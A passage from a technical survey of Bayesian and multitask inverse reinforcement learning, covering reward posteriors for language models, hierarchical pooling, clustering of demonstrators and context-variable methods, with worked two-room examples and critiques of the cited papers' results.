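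Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a reward posterior in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' behaviour. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained model with one from the original, and used the Boltzmann rule as the likelihood for a choice between the two. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation, with a normal prior on the weights and a variational posterior that treats the weights as independent. They repeated the test with a reward for helpfulness.

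| | Toxicity, 1B model | Toxicity, 8B model | Helpfulness, 1B model | Helpfulness, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Brier score for pairs | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Separation of single texts (0.5 is chance) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The method ranks 75.2 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so it clearly recovers something about the reward. The evidence on calibration is weaker. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, and that squared gap is at least 0.25 for every wrongly ranked pair. With 24.8 percent of pairs wrong, the score cannot be below 0.062, yet the reported score is 0.053. The two rows must therefore describe different predictions, perhaps because Bou and colleagues rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration.

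They also report that the posterior narrowed as they added data in five rounds, and that it was narrower for the larger model. Their measure is the sum of the log variances of all the weights, so it tends to fall further when there are more weights. If there is one weight for each number in a model's internal representation (2,048 for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger), the average weight was less certain in the larger model.

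The posterior's spread was useful for detecting unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected texts from the rest with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The mean reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier scored 0.58 at most. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. With a linear reward, the variance grows with the size of the features whether or not the inferred reward is correct, which explains much of that correlation.

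Finally, they used the inferred reward to train the original 1-billion-parameter model. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With posteriors from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. These runs used only the posterior mean, so the experiment does not show whether a cautious objective would have prevented the failure in the first round.

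## Learning many tasks through a shared prior

The methods so far assume that all the demonstrations reflect one reward function, but records of behaviour often mix several. Hospital notes contain the decisions of many doctors, and a laboratory animal may look for food one day and shelter the next. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat both cases as one statistical problem in which each task has its own unknown reward function and its own demonstrations. A task can stand for one of an expert's goals, or for one of several experts who do the same job but care about different things. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf wanted to use the method to analyse behavioural experiments and to learn from several teachers at once.

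The simplest approach, which statisticians call complete pooling, is to combine all the data and assume that everyone shares one reward function. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, note that pooling experts with distinct preferences produces an averaged reward that fits no individual expert well. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same problem in the reward models used to train language models, where annotators use a 0-to-100 scale differently and the fitted model matches only an "average rater".

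The opposite approach, no pooling, infers each person's reward function separately. This respects the differences between people but wastes information, because the behaviour of a hundred earlier visitors to a building is evidence of what the next visitor probably likes. Partial pooling, the intermediate approach, gives each person a separate reward function but assumes that all of them come from one population, whose make-up the observer learns from everyone's behaviour.

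A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, compares the three approaches on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season, using each player's first 45 times at bat. Roberto Clemente got 18 hits, and his estimated chance of a hit was 0.40 with no pooling and 0.32 with partial pooling. Complete pooling, which treats all the players as equal, gave everyone 0.27. Clemente's rate over the rest of the season was 0.35. Across all 18 players, the typical (root-mean-square) error against the rest of the season was 0.068 with no pooling, 0.042 with partial pooling and 0.040 with complete pooling. Complete pooling was therefore slightly the most accurate overall, although it was the furthest off for Clemente. Partial pooling was nearly as accurate and didn't require anyone to decide beforehand how similar the players were.

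### Ten people in the two-room building

For rewards, a hierarchical model has the form

P(φ, r₁, …, r_M | D) ∝ P(φ) × P(r₁|φ) P(D₁|r₁) × … × P(r_M|φ) P(D_M|r_M)

Here φ describes the population, r_m is the reward function of task m, and D_m is that task's demonstrations. P(r|φ) is the prior that all the tasks share, and P(φ) is the hyperprior, a distribution over possible priors. One task's demonstrations affect conclusions about another task's reward function only through what they reveal about φ, so they would be irrelevant if the observer already knew φ.

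Suppose ten people each walk through the two-room building once. Each has either the reward function (1,0), which favours the left room, or (0,1), which favours the right. With β = 0.2, each person picks their preferred room with probability 0.858. The share θ of people who prefer left is unknown, and the hyperprior makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Nine people go left and one goes right.

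The one person who went right still has a probability of about 57 percent of preferring the left room. For a given θ, a person goes left with probability 0.142 + 0.716θ, so the other nine people's choices of left make high values of θ more probable. Averaging over θ gives a probability of 0.89, or odds of 8.2 to 1, that the tenth person prefers left, before that person has moved. Going right is 6.05 times as likely for someone who prefers right, so that choice lowers the odds to 8.2 / 6.05, or about 1.35 to 1.

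| Assumption | Each of the nine prefers left | The odd one out prefers left |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward functions | 86% | 14% |
| Shared prior, θ unknown | 97% | 57% |
| One common reward function | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

Pooling makes the observer more certain about the first nine people and allows that the tenth may have made a mistake. More data from the tenth person soon outweigh the influence of the others. If that person goes right a second time, the probability that they prefer left falls to 18 percent, and after a third time it is below 4 percent.

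The risk of pooling falls mainly on people with unusual preferences. Suppose 90 percent of a large population prefers the left room, and an observer who knows this sees one choice from each person. Guessing from that choice alone is right 86 percent of the time, both for people who prefer left and for people who prefer right. With pooling, the best guess is left even for people who went right, which is correct for 90 percent of the population but wrong for everyone who prefers the right room. An apprentice that serves many people could raise its average score this way while failing the same minority every time. Keeping the probabilities helps, since a 60 percent chance that someone who went right prefers left is a good reason to ask that person before acting.

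The result also depends heavily on β. If everyone had β = 1, mistakes would be so rare that the odd one out would prefer left with a probability of only about 0.1 percent. We cannot tell which β is right from one choice per person, because careless people with the same preference could make the same choices as careful people with different preferences. Repeated choices by the same people can help, since a careless person will sometimes switch rooms.

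*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes another approach, in which everyone shares a reward function but each demonstrator has a separate level of noise or β. More reliable demonstrators then have more influence on the inferred reward. In the two-room building, the model can only explain someone who consistently disagrees with the majority as careless.

A hyperprior also guards against overconfidence about the population. *PEBS* is an empirical Bayes method, meaning that it estimates the shared prior from the data. The simplest such method, maximum likelihood, picks the single best-fitting population. In the ten-person example, if everyone preferred left, people would still go left only 86 percent of the time on average, but the observed rate is 90 percent. The best-fitting θ is therefore 1, and an observer who adopts it concludes that the odd one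 out certainly prefers left. No number of later choices by that person could change this conclusion unless the observer re-estimated θ. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf avoid this problem by averaging over possible populations.

### A shared prior over full reward functions

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call their first model the multitask reward-policy prior. It assumes that a population, made up of a distribution over reward functions and a distribution over β, is drawn from the hyperprior. Each task then gets its own reward function and β from that population, and its demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule with that β throughout.

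The prior over rewards is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. It has one positive parameter per state. A state's average reward is its parameter divided by the total of all the parameters, and a larger total makes the tasks more alike. With parameters of 2, 6 and 2 for the hall, left room and right room, the left room's reward has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across tasks. With 20, 60 and 20, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.05. Learning these parameters therefore determines how much to pool information across tasks.

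Fixing the total reward at one only partly separates the reward function from β, although Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say that it clearly separates them. The observer can't double every reward and halve β, because the rewards would then add up to two, but can still add a constant to every reward and rescale. Take rewards of (0, 1, 0) for the hall, left room and right room, with β = 0.2. Adding 1 to each and dividing by the new total of 4 gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). With β = 0.8, this reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour in the two-room building. The fixed total rules out any β below 0.2, since no difference between rooms can exceed 1, but the choice among larger values still depends on the prior. Requiring the lowest reward to be zero as well would remove this particular ambiguity.

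### The Monte Carlo algorithm and its weights

The simplest algorithm for this model guesses from the prior and keeps score:

1. Draw a candidate population from the hyperprior.
2. For each task, draw a reward function and a β from that population.
3. Solve the planning problem for each reward function, and compute the probability p_m that the resulting Boltzmann policy gives to the actions demonstrated in task m.
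4. Repeat the first three steps K times. Give draw k a weight q_k equal to the product of its p_m over all tasks, divided by the total of these products over all draws.
5. Estimate the reward function of each task as the weighted average of the K reward functions drawn for it.

The fourth line of the printed version mistakenly draws the reward functions from ξ, the paper's symbol for a distribution over policies, instead of ψ, the distribution over reward functions.

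The multiplication in step 4 is a more serious problem. A draw gets a high weight only if its guesses are good for every task, so one bad guess out of twenty is enough to make the weight low. Suppose that one person in ten prefers the right room and that each person has made enough choices to make their preference certain. A draw is then useful only if its guesses are correct for everyone. With a uniform hyperprior on θ, the chance of this is 1 in 110 for ten people, 1 in 3,990 for twenty and about 1 in 108 million for fifty.

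Weighting draws from one distribution to represent another is called importance sampling. Its users monitor the effective sample size, 1 / Σ q_k², which is K if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. In the original ten-person example, with one choice each, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 775 equally weighted ones. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that the effective sample size is roughly K/ρ, where ρ measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If a problem consists of independent parts, their values of ρ multiply, so the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. *Importance Sampling* (2015) explains that in high dimensions the largest weight approaches one and the effective sample size falls to one.

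Tasks are independent once the population is fixed, so this result applies directly to the reward functions in step 2. If ρ were only 2 for each task, twenty tasks would reduce a million draws to about one.

Longer demonstrations also make the answer harder for this algorithm to find, even though they make it clearer. For linear problems with normal noise, Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula implies that ten times as much data requires 10^(k/2) times as many draws, where k is the number of quantities that the data determine. With four such quantities, that is a hundred times as many.

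The hand calculation for the ten people avoided much of the problem by averaging over each person's possible preferences before multiplying. A program can do the same for each population by drawing many reward functions per task, averaging their likelihoods within the task, and then multiplying the averages across tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also offer a Metropolis–Hastings version, which is a Markov chain method like PolicyWalk. It doesn't depend on lucky draws from the prior in the same way, but it needs good proposals.

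### Starting from the policy

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf were not satisfied with the Boltzmann rule, which they call awkward and hard to justify. Their second model, the multitask policy optimality prior, replaces it with a belief about how close to optimal the demonstrator is. The inference runs in a different order:

1. Infer the policy from the demonstrations, without considering rewards. In the two-room building with a uniform prior on the chance of going left, nine choices of left and one of right by the same person give an average chance of 10/12, or 0.83.
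2. Choose a prior on ε, a limit on how much value the policy loses compared with the optimal one. An exponential distribution, for example, makes small losses the most plausible.
3. For each policy and each ε, find the set R_ε of reward functions under which the policy loses less than ε from every starting state. Spread the probability over this set in proportion to a chosen measure λ.

The posterior averages the result over the plausible policies and over ε:

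P(r|D) = ∫ P(r|π) dP(π|D), where P(r|π) = ∫ P(r|ε,π) dP(ε)

and P(r|ε,π) is λ(r)/λ(R_ε) for reward functions in the set and zero for all others.

If the list of candidate reward functions is finite, a computer can do this with a table called the loss matrix. It has a row for each policy sampled from the policy posterior and a column for each candidate reward function. Each entry is the largest value loss over starting states:

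ℓ(i,j) = maxₛ [V*(s,r_j) − V^πᵢ(s,r_j)]

Here are three possible rows for the two-room building. The hall has a reward of 0, and the columns give the rewards of the left and right rooms.

| Sampled policy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left 50% of the time | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes left 86% of the time | 1.28 | 7.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

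The set R_ε includes a reward function once ε grows past that function's loss. The set stays the same between neighbouring losses, so the integral over ε becomes a short sum.

### The constant reward again

The two zeros in every row are a warning, because they put the constant rewards in R_ε for every policy and every ε.

Suppose unlimited data show that the demonstrator goes left 86 percent of the time. Let λ give the four candidates equal weight, and let the prior on ε be exponential with mean 1. With probability 0.72, ε is below 1.28, and only the two constant reward functions qualify. With probability 0.28, ε lies between 1.28 and 7.72, and (1,0) also qualifies, with all three equally probable. The posterior probability of (1,0) is only 9 percent, while the two constant rewards have 45 percent each. Even if the demonstrator always went left, the constant rewards would keep about two-thirds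 of the probability. Under the normalised Boltzmann likelihood with β = 0.2, ten choices of left were enough to give (1,0) a probability of 0.991.

If someone leaves constant rewards off the list, no remaining candidate qualifies for ε below 1.28, so λ(R_ε) is zero and the formula divides by zero. The natural repair is to consider only values of ε large enough for at least one candidate to qualify. The change in λ then raises the probability of (1,0) from 9 percent to 99.9 percent, even though the behaviour is the same.

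With continuous rewards, exactly constant functions normally have probability zero, but nearly constant ones have a similar effect. Suppose λ gives equal weight to every value of d between −1 and 1, where d is the left room's reward minus the right room's. A demonstrator who goes left 86 percent of the time loses 1.28d if d is positive and 7.72|d| if it is negative. For any ε below 1.28, the values of d that keep this loss within ε run from −ε/7.72 to ε/1.28, and 86 percent of this range is positive. For larger ε the share is smaller. However much data the observer collects, the probability that the demonstrator prefers the left room never rises above 86 percent.

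This is because the demonstrations determine only P(π|D), while P(r|π) depends entirely on λ and the prior on ε. In the Boltzmann model with a known β, the data at least distinguish between equivalence classes, but here that also depends on the chosen measure. I still hesitate to call this a defect in itself, because someone who does not specify how rewards lead to mistakes has less reason to infer a reward from how often the mistakes occur.

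### How many samples the method needs

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the sampling error of the policy-optimality method. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V̂ is the value function computed from K sampled policies, then

E[max |V − V̂|] ≤ (2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.35, on a scale where values can reach 10. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples.

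The proof has a small gap. The theorem concerns the largest error over all points, but the proof bounds the error at one point at a time, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples strays from its mean. If the points are the states of a finite environment, the standard fix is to divide the permitted failure probability among them. For 100 states, the result then holds with a slightly looser bound, 0.41 instead of 0.35.

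The theorem covers only finite sets of reward functions. For other cases, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw a finite number from a prior, and the bound doesn't account for the error this adds. The bound also doesn't limit how far the posterior can be from the demonstrator's true reward function. With enough samples, the method will estimate the 9 percent in the example above very precisely.

Another problem is that the multitask algorithm, as printed, passes no information from one task's demonstrations to another's. Each repetition draws a candidate prior over policies from the hyperprior, then samples each task's policy using only that task's demonstrations. No step gives more weight to the candidate priors that explain the other tasks well, so the odd one out among the ten people would gain nothing from the other nine. Weighting the candidates by how well they predict all the tasks would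 restore the pooling, but it would require computing another product over tasks.

### A later version of the same idea

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, also infer the policy first, but they replace the sets R_ε with a smooth penalty. They weight each reward function by its prior probability times exp(−c × gap), where the gap is how far the policy is from optimal under that reward function and c sets the strength of the penalty.

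They try two gaps. One is the most value any agent could gain by changing its policy, counting a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed policy and the Boltzmann response to the same rewards. The second gap is much better at penalising constant rewards. A constant reward predicts an even split between the rooms, which is 0.285 away from a policy that goes left 86 percent of the time. The reward function (1,0) with β = 0.2 predicts the policy exactly, so its gap is zero. With c = 10, the constant reward gets about 17 times less weight relative to its prior. This ratio depends on c and doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, so the user's choice of c still limits how much can be learned from the data.

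Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the methods on random three-player games with 512 states. Each player's reward combined its own intrinsic reward with a share of the other players' rewards, weighted by a parameter called altruism. The methods had to infer the intrinsic rewards and the altruism parameter from 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, divided among four groups of players. The two columns report errors on different scales.

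| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy first, gap from the Boltzmann response | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Policy first, gap in value | 0.392 | 0.338 |
| Direct Boltzmann likelihood | 0.040 | 0.091 |

The choice of gap mattered more than whether the method started from the policy or used the likelihood directly. The Boltzmann gap did well even though the simulated players followed the equilibrium version of the Boltzmann rule, which the direct method assumes. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that fitting equilibria becomes harder with larger datasets, so the direct method may have done worse because of computational difficulty rather than its assumptions. When all the demonstrations came from a single group, the direct method did better than both policy-first methods. Villin and Dimitrakakis also say it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

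### The 2011 experiments

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's first experiment used the chain task, a row of states in which the agent can advance towards the far end or return to the start, and sometimes slips. In the five-state version, with γ = 0.95, the demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that explored at random 1 percent of the time. For the reward-policy model, a single Metropolis–Hastings chain did slightly better than several parallel chains or simple Monte Carlo sampling.

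They then compared the reward-policy model with an imitator on 1, 2, 5 and 10 chain tasks, keeping the total number of demonstrations at ten. The model's advantage grew with the number of tasks. This fits the idea that a shared prior helps, but it doesn't isolate the prior's effect. Some of the growing advantage may come from the imitator getting worse, since it has ten demonstrations of the same behaviour when there is one task but only one demonstration per task when there are ten. A Bayesian learner that treated each task separately would have been a more informative comparison.

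Another test used a single chain task with demonstrations of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, long enough for the imitator to perform rather well. The policy-optimality method consistently outperformed the imitator. The Monte Carlo version of the reward-policy model converged slowly, as the theory of importance sampling predicts, because long demonstrations leave few draws from the prior with appreciable weight. The policy-optimality method avoids this problem by sampling policies directly from their posterior.

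The main multitask experiment used random environments. For each population, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew the Dirichlet parameters from a gamma distribution and then drew a reward function for each task from the resulting Dirichlet. Each task had one demonstration of 50 steps by a Boltzmann demonstrator. In one series they fixed the number of tasks at 20 and varied β from 2 to 8. In the other they fixed β at 8 and varied the number of tasks, with results plotted for up to about 60. They averaged the results over 100 runs and compared these policies:

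- the demonstrator's own policy
- the Metropolis–Hastings version of the reward-policy model
- the single-task model of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, which assumed that all the demonstrations shared one reward function
- the linear programme of Ng and Russell
- PolicyWalk
- the game-theoretic algorithm of Syed and Schapire

The single-task model found policies that beat the demonstrator's, and the multitask model did clearly better than both. As the number of tasks grew, the multitask model's advantage increased and the single-task model slowly got worse. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf take this as a sign that the multitask model estimated the population well.

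Surprisingly, a model with one reward function for twenty different tasks beat the demonstrators, possibly because the tasks were similar. The gamma distribution had parameters 1 and 10. If the 10 is a scale, the Dirichlet parameters average 10, and the reward of a state with a parameter of 10 varies by only about a third of its mean from task to task. Complete pooling would work fairly well for tasks this similar, as it did for the baseball players.

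In the experiment, allowing tasks to differ worked better than forcing one reward function on all of them. The experiment didn't measure how much the shared prior improves on separate inference, because none of the plotted methods applied the same Bayesian model to each task on its own. With only 50 steps per task, the improvement could well be large. The simulated tasks also suited the multitask model unusually well, since their rewards came from a single Dirichlet population and their demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule. If people fall into a few sharply different groups, a model that sorts them into clusters may be needed. Pooling also can't reveal the reward of the hall if no one ever has the option to stay there.

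## Other ways to relate tasks: clusters, latent variables and low rank

Suppose half the visitors to a building come for a library on the left and half for a café on the right. A prior centred on the average visitor fits hardly any of them, so an observer would do better to sort them into groups.

### A fixed number of intentions

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) assume at most K intentions, each with its own reward function, and that every demonstration follows exactly one of them. Two demonstrations therefore share the whole reward function if they have the same intention, and nothing otherwise. The observer chooses K but does not know which intention each demonstration follows.

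They fit the groups by expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating who belongs where and refitting each group:

1. Pick K sets of reward weights and K group shares ρⱼ at random.
2. Compute the probability zᵢⱼ that demonstration i belongs to group j. It is proportional to ρⱼ times the probability that group j's Boltzmann policy gives to the demonstrated actions.
3. Set each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities.
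4. Refit each group's reward weights to all the demonstrations, counting demonstration i with weight zᵢⱼ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 4 is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with weighted data, so almost any existing method can do it. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven and got the best results from those that maximise a likelihood.

Suppose four people each walk through the two-room building three times. One goes left all three times, one twice, one once and one never. The algorithm starts with two groups of equal shares and β = 0.2. Group 1 initially values the left room 1 more than the right, and group 2 does the reverse. The person who went left twice then has an 86 percent probability of belonging to group 1. When each person's walks are weighted by their probability of belonging to group 1, the group goes left 81 percent of the time, so step 4 lowers its preference for the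 left room from 1 to 0.80. Over further rounds, the preference settles at 0.73. If both groups had started out indifferent, everyone would belong equally to both, and further rounds would never separate the groups. Random starting weights avoid an exact tie, but the search can still end in a poor grouping.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tested the method on human behaviour, using a simulated highway with three lanes and an off-road strip on each side. One person imitated four styles of driving:

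- "safe" avoided both collisions and the off-road strips
- "student" avoided collisions but didn't mind going off-road
- "demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road
- "nasty" hit every car and didn't mind going off-road

The recordings lasted from ten seconds to two minutes. The algorithm ran for ten rounds with K = 6, and an apprentice then watched a new recording in the student style. The apprentice averaged the groups' reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and planned for that average, as in Ramachandran and Amir's mean-reward theorem. It earned more reward than an apprentice that learned only from the new recording, and more than one that treated all the recordings as coming from a single driver.

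This test favours clustering because one person acted out four distinct styles, so the groups existed by design. If caution varied smoothly from driver to driver, no value of K would be right, and the algorithm would divide the range at arbitrary points and treat all drivers between two of those points as identical.

### Letting the number of groups grow

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim avoid choosing K by using a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings with any number of groups. If M demonstrations already have groups, the next one joins group j, which has nⱼ members, with probability nⱼ/(M + η). It starts a new group with probability η/(M + η), and the new group's reward function is drawn from an ordinary prior over rewards. With η = 1, the expected number of groups under this prior is about 2.9 for 10 demonstrations,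 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000.

Their sampler works as follows:

1. For each demonstration, propose a group by the rule above, counting only the other demonstrations. If the group is new, draw its reward function from the prior.
2. Accept or reject the move as PolicyWalk does, using the ratio of the demonstration's likelihood under the proposed group's rewards to its likelihood under the current group's.
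3. For each group, propose a new reward function by taking a small step up the slope of the log posterior and adding random noise. Accept or reject it by a similar rule.
4. Repeat.

The samples represent a posterior over both the grouping and the reward functions. Unlike expectation maximisation, this method also allows a new visitor to start a new group. If ten earlier visitors fall into groups of nine and one, and η = 1, the eleventh joins the large group with prior probability 9/11, the small group with probability 1/11, and a new group with probability 1/11.

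Choi and Kim compared the methods on three simulated drivers. The first two avoided collisions and drove fast, one in the left lane and one in the right. The third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver contributed three recordings of 40 steps, and the table gives averages over ten data sets.

| Method | Groups found | Value lost, original recordings | Value lost, new recording |
|---|---|---|---|
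| Separate inference for each recording | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Expectation maximisation, K = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| Expectation maximisation, K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

When given the correct number of groups, expectation maximisation did far worse than no grouping. It often found only two groups, merging drivers with different aims. A reward function fitted to both a careful driver and one who seeks collisions suits neither. Extra groups made such mergers less likely. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) addresses the same weakness by clustering the demonstrations by their features and starting the algorithm from those clusters.

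Choi and Kim's last test used the game *Mario Bros.*, with three runs by each of four players: an all-round expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and one who avoided both coins and enemies. The sampler found five groups. It put one of the coin collector's runs with the expert's, which Choi and Kim count as its only error. It also split the enemy killer's runs between two groups, but this did little harm because both groups had a positive reward for killing enemies and a negative one for collecting coins. Expectation maximisation failed to match the runs to the players even after 100 restarts.

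Both methods assume that a demonstrator's reward function stays the same throughout a demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* gives the counterexample of a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and switches to another route when an electronic toll comes into effect. A single reward function could explain the switch if the observer's state description included the toll, but otherwise the driver seems to have changed goals halfway.

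### Splitting one demonstration into subgoals

Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), apply the same kind of prior to the individual steps of a demonstration. They assume that each step aims at a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward while every other state has a reward of zero. Steps in the same group share a subgoal, and the number of groups is again open. The algorithm has five steps:

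1. For each state that the demonstrator visited, solve the planning problem in which only that state has a reward.
2. Put all the recorded steps in one group and draw a subgoal for it.
3. Redraw each group's subgoal, with probability proportional to its prior times the likelihood of the group's steps.
4. Redraw each step's group, with probability proportional to the Dirichlet-process rule times the likelihood of the step under that group's subgoal.
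5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

In the printed formula for step 3, Michini and How add the likelihoods of the steps. Their own independence assumption requires multiplying them.

The new method does all its planning before the sampling starts. In a grid of 400 cells, this preparation took 15.3 seconds and each later round took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds per round for the 2007 Bayesian method. In one test, the new method converged in about 20 rounds, or 20 seconds including preparation. The 2007 method needed about 100 rounds, or more than five minutes, to reach the same accuracy.

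Another test used demonstrations that visited three places in turn and then returned to the start. Michini and How's method recovered all four subgoals. Three methods that look for one reward function, including the 2007 one, never converged, because a simple reward based on state can't explain why an agent leaves a place and later returns.

Positive subgoals cannot represent dislikes. If a demonstrator in the two-room building goes left only to avoid the right room, this model can only represent the demonstrator as wanting to reach the left room. Restricting subgoals to visited states also assumes that the demonstrator reached every goal. The ten visitors with the outdated floor plan wanted the left room but visited only the hall and the right room, so the left room would not be a candidate subgoal.

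The model also ignores the order of the steps, so shuffling them would not change the posterior. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, use the order by looking for the explanation in which the reward function changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval as far back as one reward function can explain the behaviour before starting another. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes when the observer knows the demonstrator's policy at every time step.

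### Keeping tasks close to their average

Clustering treats separate groups as unrelated, so the observer has to learn twice that the two fast drivers like speed and avoid collisions. Gleave and Habryka (2018) make this objection in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Hierarchical Bayesian inference does share such information, but they thought it required too much computation even for moderately large environments. They instead used the maximum-entropy framework, which requires less computation and returns one reward function per task.

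They assume that the reward weights θᵢ of most tasks lie near the average θ̄ of all tasks, and they maximise

log P(Dᵢ|θᵢ) − ½ λ |θᵢ − θ̄|²

In the printed version, a plus sign precedes the penalty, but the gradient they give has the correct sign. Each round of the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the best policy for each task's current weights, with the usual bonus for acting unpredictably.
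2. Compare how much of each feature that policy collects with how much the demonstrator collected, and raise the weights of features that the demonstrator collected more of.
3. Move each task's weights towards the average, by an amount proportional to λ and to their distance from it.
4. Recompute the average.

This amounts to finding the most probable rewards under a normal prior with variance 1/λ. The user has to choose λ, whereas a hyperprior would let the observer learn from the data how much tasks differ. Suppose earlier visitors valued the left room 1 more than the right on average, and a new visitor, with β = 0.2, goes right once. If λ = 10, the estimate of the new visitor's preference for the left room is 0.85, close to the earlier average. The estimate falls to 0.06 if λ = 1, and to −1.12, a preference for the right room, if λ = 0.1.

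Gleave and Habryka tested the method in a 9-by-9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated demonstrator liked silver, one liked gold and one liked both, but they agreed about everything else. The method received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two of them and between 1 and 100 from the third. It found a near-optimal policy for the third after two demonstrations in all five runs. Learning from the third demonstrator alone took at least 50 demonstrations in every run. Pooling all the data worked for the demonstrator who liked both metals, but never produced a policy with a positive return for either of the others.

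The three demonstrators differed in only two of five rewards, so a penalty on distance from the average suits them. It would work badly for the library and café visitors because it would pull both groups towards an average that describes neither. The penalty's strength, λ, mattered less with more data, and every λ from 0.01 to 1 gave near-optimal results after 20 demonstrations.

When a neural network computes the rewards, a small change in one weight can alter them greatly, so similar weights don't imply similar rewards. Gleave and Habryka therefore tried to learn a shared starting point for training instead. Their prototype picks a task, trains the reward network on it for a few steps with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. The assumption is now that a good reward function for any task is a few training steps from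 the starting point.

They tried this on a simulated car between two hills, with a flag on each hill. One flag was worth 100 points and the other −100. The method worked when the good flag was always on the same side. When the side varied from run to run and only colour identified the good flag, ordinary adversarial training failed even with 100 demonstrations, so the shared starting point had no learning to speed up.

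### A hidden variable for each task

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, assume that all tasks share one reward function f(s,a,m) and differ only in a hidden variable m, called the context. In a maze, m might encode the position of the goal. The observer has unlabeled demonstrations from a mix of tasks and does not know which contexts are common.

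Their method, PEMIRL, trains three neural networks together. The first takes a demonstration and outputs a distribution over m, the second computes the reward f(s,a,m), and the third is a policy that depends on m. Each round of training goes roughly like this:

1. Sample some demonstrations and infer a context for each.
2. Run the policy with those contexts.
3. Adjust the inference and reward networks so that the context can be recovered from the behaviour that the rewards produce.
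4. Adjust the reward network to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's attempts.
5. Train the policy on the resulting rewards.

Step 3 is necessary because the reward network could otherwise ignore m and learn one average reward for all tasks. Its derivation assumes deterministic transitions.

After one demonstration of a new task, PEMIRL did about as well as imitation methods with the same kind of context variable. Inferring rewards became an advantage when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration, by moving a barrier in a maze or disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The table gives average returns (higher is better).

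| | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy with context, reused | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| PEMIRL's policy, reused | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy, trained on a reward without context | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert trained on the true reward | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL's own policy failed in the changed environments, but a new policy trained by trial and error on PEMIRL's reward function did better. Even with the new policy, the ant received less than half the expert's reward.

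The assumption fails for a task that needs a new kind of reward. If every visitor in the training data wanted either the left room or the right, the contexts encode only that difference. A visitor who wants to stay in the hall would still receive one of those contexts.

### What a single estimate leaves out

Mandyam and colleagues object that methods with context-dependent rewards return a point estimate rather than a posterior. This is only partly true of PEMIRL, which has a point estimate of the reward network but infers a distribution over contexts. It can represent uncertainty about which familiar task a demonstration belongs to, but not about what a context implies for rewards in states no demonstrator visited.

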